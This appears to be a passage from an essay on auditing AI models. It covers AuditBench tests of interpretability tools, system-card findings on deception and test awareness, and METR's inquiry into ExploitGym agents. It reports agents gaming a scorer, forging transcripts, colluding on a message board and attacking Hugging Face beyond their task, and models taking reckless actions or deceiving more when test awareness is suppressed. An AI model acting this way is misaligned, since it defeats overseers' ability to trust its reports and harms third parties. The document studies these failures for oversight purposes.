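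The *white-box* tools, which read or change a model's activations, had mixed results. They included *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into features that people can name, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter secrecy training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

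This result is weaker than one might expect from tools that bypass what a model says. But the investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a more capable one might use its tools better. They also gave it readings from 50 general prompts, so the readings may contain little evidence of a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

### A clue is enough to find a behaviour

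Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when somebody discusses specific legislation. In one version of this test, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs without extra tools and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias became obvious. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the expanded black-box tools.

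In this case the white-box tools suggested a topic, and the investigator then confirmed the bias by talking to the model. The investigator did not need to find where in the network the bias came from, because a correct answer in *AuditBench* is a description of the behaviour.

The benchmark is poor evidence against methods that trace mechanisms, because it included no attribution graphs or causal tracing. It also tests only the discovery of unknown behaviours, and a method might do badly at that while being good at explaining how a known behaviour arises.

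None of the white-box tools helped uncover the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The investigator found it with expanded user sampling in 15 of 16 runs for the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 for the one trained on conversations. When the models had to write messages from users, they invented users who said they worked for Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the models treated people from other companies.

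An investigator can also fail to use a good clue. Some models write code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder gave a good hint by finding features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty hindered the investigation because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

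False alarms could be a serious problem in a real audit, and these success rates provide little information about them. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the investigator could never be wrong in concluding that a model had one. It could also make ten guesses without penalty. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about a commercial model, nine of them wrong, would create a lot of work for its developer and might not convince anyone that the tenth was right.

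The researchers trained each planted behaviour into the model separately, in one short burst. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A harmful tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to read. It might also be impossible to describe in a sentence, whereas all 14 planted behaviours can be.

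The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a leading commercial model, so auditors can't use either figure to estimate how much they would miss when auditing one.

### What internal examination adds to a system card

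Companies report their own audits of deployed models in *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and risks when it is released. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic said it had experimented with attribution graphs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The autoencoder read activations about two thirds of the way through the model, and researchers used gradients to estimate which features had affected the output.

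A later model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In the model's card, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them.

This finding makes it less likely that the model failed to recognise the actions as forbidden. If it did recognise them, telling it more clearly what is forbidden may not help. But the finding doesn't explain why the model acted, because the representation may have had no influence on the action, as was true of some contents of the J-space. Researchers could test this by strengthening the features for wrongdoing. If the model then stops, those features can influence the action.

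Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, and the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model in April 2026. Although the experiment did not locate a decision to deceive, it showed that the model's good results in ordinary tests depended partly on a representation that might be absent in real use, so an auditor should trust those results less.

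Anthropic's main public evidence about Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, was behavioural. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the model before its release.

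Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the company's earlier verdict that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and refers to a report from August for the argument. In that report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed is judged very unlikely on four grounds:

1. Anthropic's experience with its earlier models.
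2. Its experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial.
3. The particular training processes used for these models.
4. The results of the alignment assessment.

White-box findings belong mainly to the fourth ground. They can strengthen the verdict or cast doubt on it, but it doesn't depend on anyone having traced a decision through the network. The overall argument also relies on safeguards that would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

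A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some verdicts in an earlier card were more confident than the methods warranted. One reason is that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may have reflected shared assumptions. Examining the model's internals only partly removes this problem, because language models often write the labels for features and the descriptions of activations. An auditor could check a sample of those labels by hand or have another company's model write them independently.

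An internal examination also covers only the situations that testers create, so a feature for "security bypass" can't help them detect a problem that arises only in other situations. Before employees could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to run about 12 kinds of assessment. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary as the list of features, says they found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, in monitored use.

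### Astra and signals that need no explanation

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI relied mainly on behavioural tests and monitoring. It now runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which takes considerable computing power. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI uses no white-box techniques for this purpose apart from reading the chain of thought, and that it is investing in other methods to change that.

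OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company added *activation classifiers* with GPT-5.6 to detect customers' attempts at cyber abuse. Such a classifier needs only a pattern of activations that reliably accompanies abuse, so it can detect abuse even if nobody knows how the pattern arises or whether the model's answer depends on it.

A similar classifier could have monitored the coding assistant that leaked the passwords and stopped it whenever its activations indicated that it was about to send out credentials. This would have made the company safer, but the auditor would still not know why the assistant read the whole file.

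A verdict can also be hard to check because nobody has said what result would have changed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from its more recent Mythos 5.2 is low. But he complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. On biological risks, he asks what higher score would have led to a different decision. The same question applies to white-box evidence: if an audit finds a feature for deception active in 2 per cent of runs, readers need to know whether 5 per cent would have delayed the release.

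### An attack by 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and full chains of thought. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest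 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw in their target could not be exploited. This is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, according to the benchmark's own estimate. On the message board, agents looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

To work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, the investigators compared what the agents already had with what they still wanted. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so stealing answers would have gained them little. But they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, and METR concluded that this seemed to be the main motive for the attack.

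The inference is fairly strong because the agents' reasoning, their messages and the order of events all support it. It still relies partly on chains of thought, which can omit or misstate the real reasons. There is some reason to trust them here, because the agents put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their actions but seemed uninterested in manipulating their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen both.

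The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer included the check they were trying to evade. OpenAI had not implemented it, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received passing scores. This false belief was therefore an important cause of the attack, and it affected hundreds of agents before any of them considered Hugging Face. An auditor who looked only for the moment when an agent decided to attack would have missed this belief.

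### Dividing responsibility

The investigators reconstructed who had contributed what by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The table below lists four agents by the names they used on the board. The last column gives an assessment, based on facts in METR's account, of whether the result would have been different without each agent.

| Agent | Contribution | Would the attack have happened without it? |
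|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | Started the main message board | Possibly, since agents had started another board about five hours earlier |
| PHASEONE[big] | Coordinated projects to deceive the scorer | Possibly, since other coordinators became more active as the attack developed |
| 38148c | Found the first opening | Unclear, since agents on the board were already searching for one |
| JAN183411 | Gained deeper access and coordinated others | Unclear, since hundreds of agents were attempting the same thing |

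PHASEONE[big] looks most like a central decision-maker. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. But its share fell from about 20 per cent at first to about 5 per cent by the day of the main attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found that nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents.

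The problem of backups recurs here on a larger scale. If an investigator had removed one coordinator, another might have taken over, as a later layer in a language model can after an earlier one is removed. The table doesn't show whether this would have happened, because nobody reran the incident without any of these agents.

A shared disposition probably explains more of the attack than any one agent's choices do. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the board's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Almost all of them had the same weights, so it isn't surprising that they responded similarly to the same messages.

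A reader's comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* points out an agent that refused. It had noticed that another agent was probably behind a set of harmful uploads, and considered this malicious. An auditor could compare its transcript with those of agents that joined after reading similar messages. If she could also run the model, she could give it the refusing agent's messages, change one at a time, and see which change made it join. This would be a good way to find the cause of an individual agent's choice without access to activations.

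### Records that the agents could alter

Logs were less reliable in this investigation than auditors normally assume. Agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. One showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out, because a good forgery is meant to be hard to detect. The agents had to take visible steps to prepare each forgery, so a reader could tell that something was wrong even where the transcripts did not show what the agent had really done.

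Because the board and the transcripts were separate records, the investigators could check one against the other. They chose 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

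The investigators could not read all this material because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis but made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

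GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have caught any. Using a model from another company for part of the analysis would have given them a useful comparison.

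### What the inquiry could not reach

The investigators could not run HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read the reasons its agents gave, but they could not change a belief or a message to see whether the agents would still join the attack. They also did not examine its activations. They therefore did not test their conclusions about motive with the kind of intervention that researchers use to test an explanation of a single model's output.

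The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, because OpenAI and METR had agreed not to cover this. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but the investigators could not follow it up.

METR had already proposed a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the inquiry would examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Finding where in training a behaviour arose may be more useful than finding where in the network it is located. If a developer finds that rewards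 for cooperation taught the agents to obey one another, it can change those rewards without knowing which weights they affected.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, had the right to redact non-public information, and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR says it disclosed in the report any removals by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. The LessWrong commenter objected to the terms and wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence comparable to those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary.

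### What inspectors may demand

European law gives inspectors some access to models without a company's invitation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the information a company has supplied is not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

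The code that runs a transformer is the same whether the model sends a password or withholds it, because the difference lies in the weights and the input. Source code is therefore less useful here than in an audit of an ordinary program, where it would be the most revealing thing to request. To trace a decision, an inspector would have to request access to the weights as one of the "other technical means". Article 92 doesn't require her to trace one, and she can find that a company has broken the rules from its documents and its model's behaviour alone.

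In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests why that could matter. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this sample's limitations, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of 1,196 for their third visit, and they revised their report substantially. An evaluator already inside the company could ask for the fuller set on the first day, but she would still depend on the company to provide it unless she could search its systems directly.

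### What each aim requires

An auditor who knows which of the four aims she is pursuing can ask for the access she needs and avoid collecting evidence for a different aim.

| Aim | Access | Tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the contents | The weights and the exact input, or saved activations | Probes, the J-lens, sparse autoencoders | Correct readings in cases where somebody already knows whether the content is present |
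| Locate the cause | The ability to rerun the system with changes; for a group of agents, records from all of them | Swaps and removals inside the network, edits to the input, message tracing | The action changes when the suspected cause changes, and nothing else explains the change |
| Predict behaviour | Extensive use of the model in realistic conditions | Simulated scenarios, varied prompts, monitoring of real use | Predictions made in advance that turn out to be right in new situations |
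| Change the system safely | The versions before and after the change, and permission to test both | Retraining, edits to weights, new limits on what the system can reach | The fault disappears in situations the developer did not train on, and no new fault appears |

Black-box access can be enough to predict a model's behaviour, and in *AuditBench* it gave better results than the white-box tools. Its main weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Auditors with white-box access can check for this by suppressing the model's representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Those without it can make their scenarios more realistic or compare the results with records of real use.

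Changing a system safely requires the longest period of observation. OpenAI could stop a repeat of the Hugging Face attack by closing the channel that the agents used to communicate, without understanding the agents. But METR reports that OpenAI's models had been improvising various message boards since at least May, so the agents might switch to another channel. To find out, an auditor would have to give the agents impossible tasks again, with the old channel closed, and monitor every other way they could communicate.

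Access to past runs depends on what people kept. The company that used the leaking coding assistant may still have its logs, while the model's developer has the weights. To recreate the activations behind the command to read the whole file, an auditor would need the exact text the assistant received and the version of the model that was running that day. If the developer had since deleted that version, the auditor could still study the log but could no longer test an explanation on the model that issued the command.
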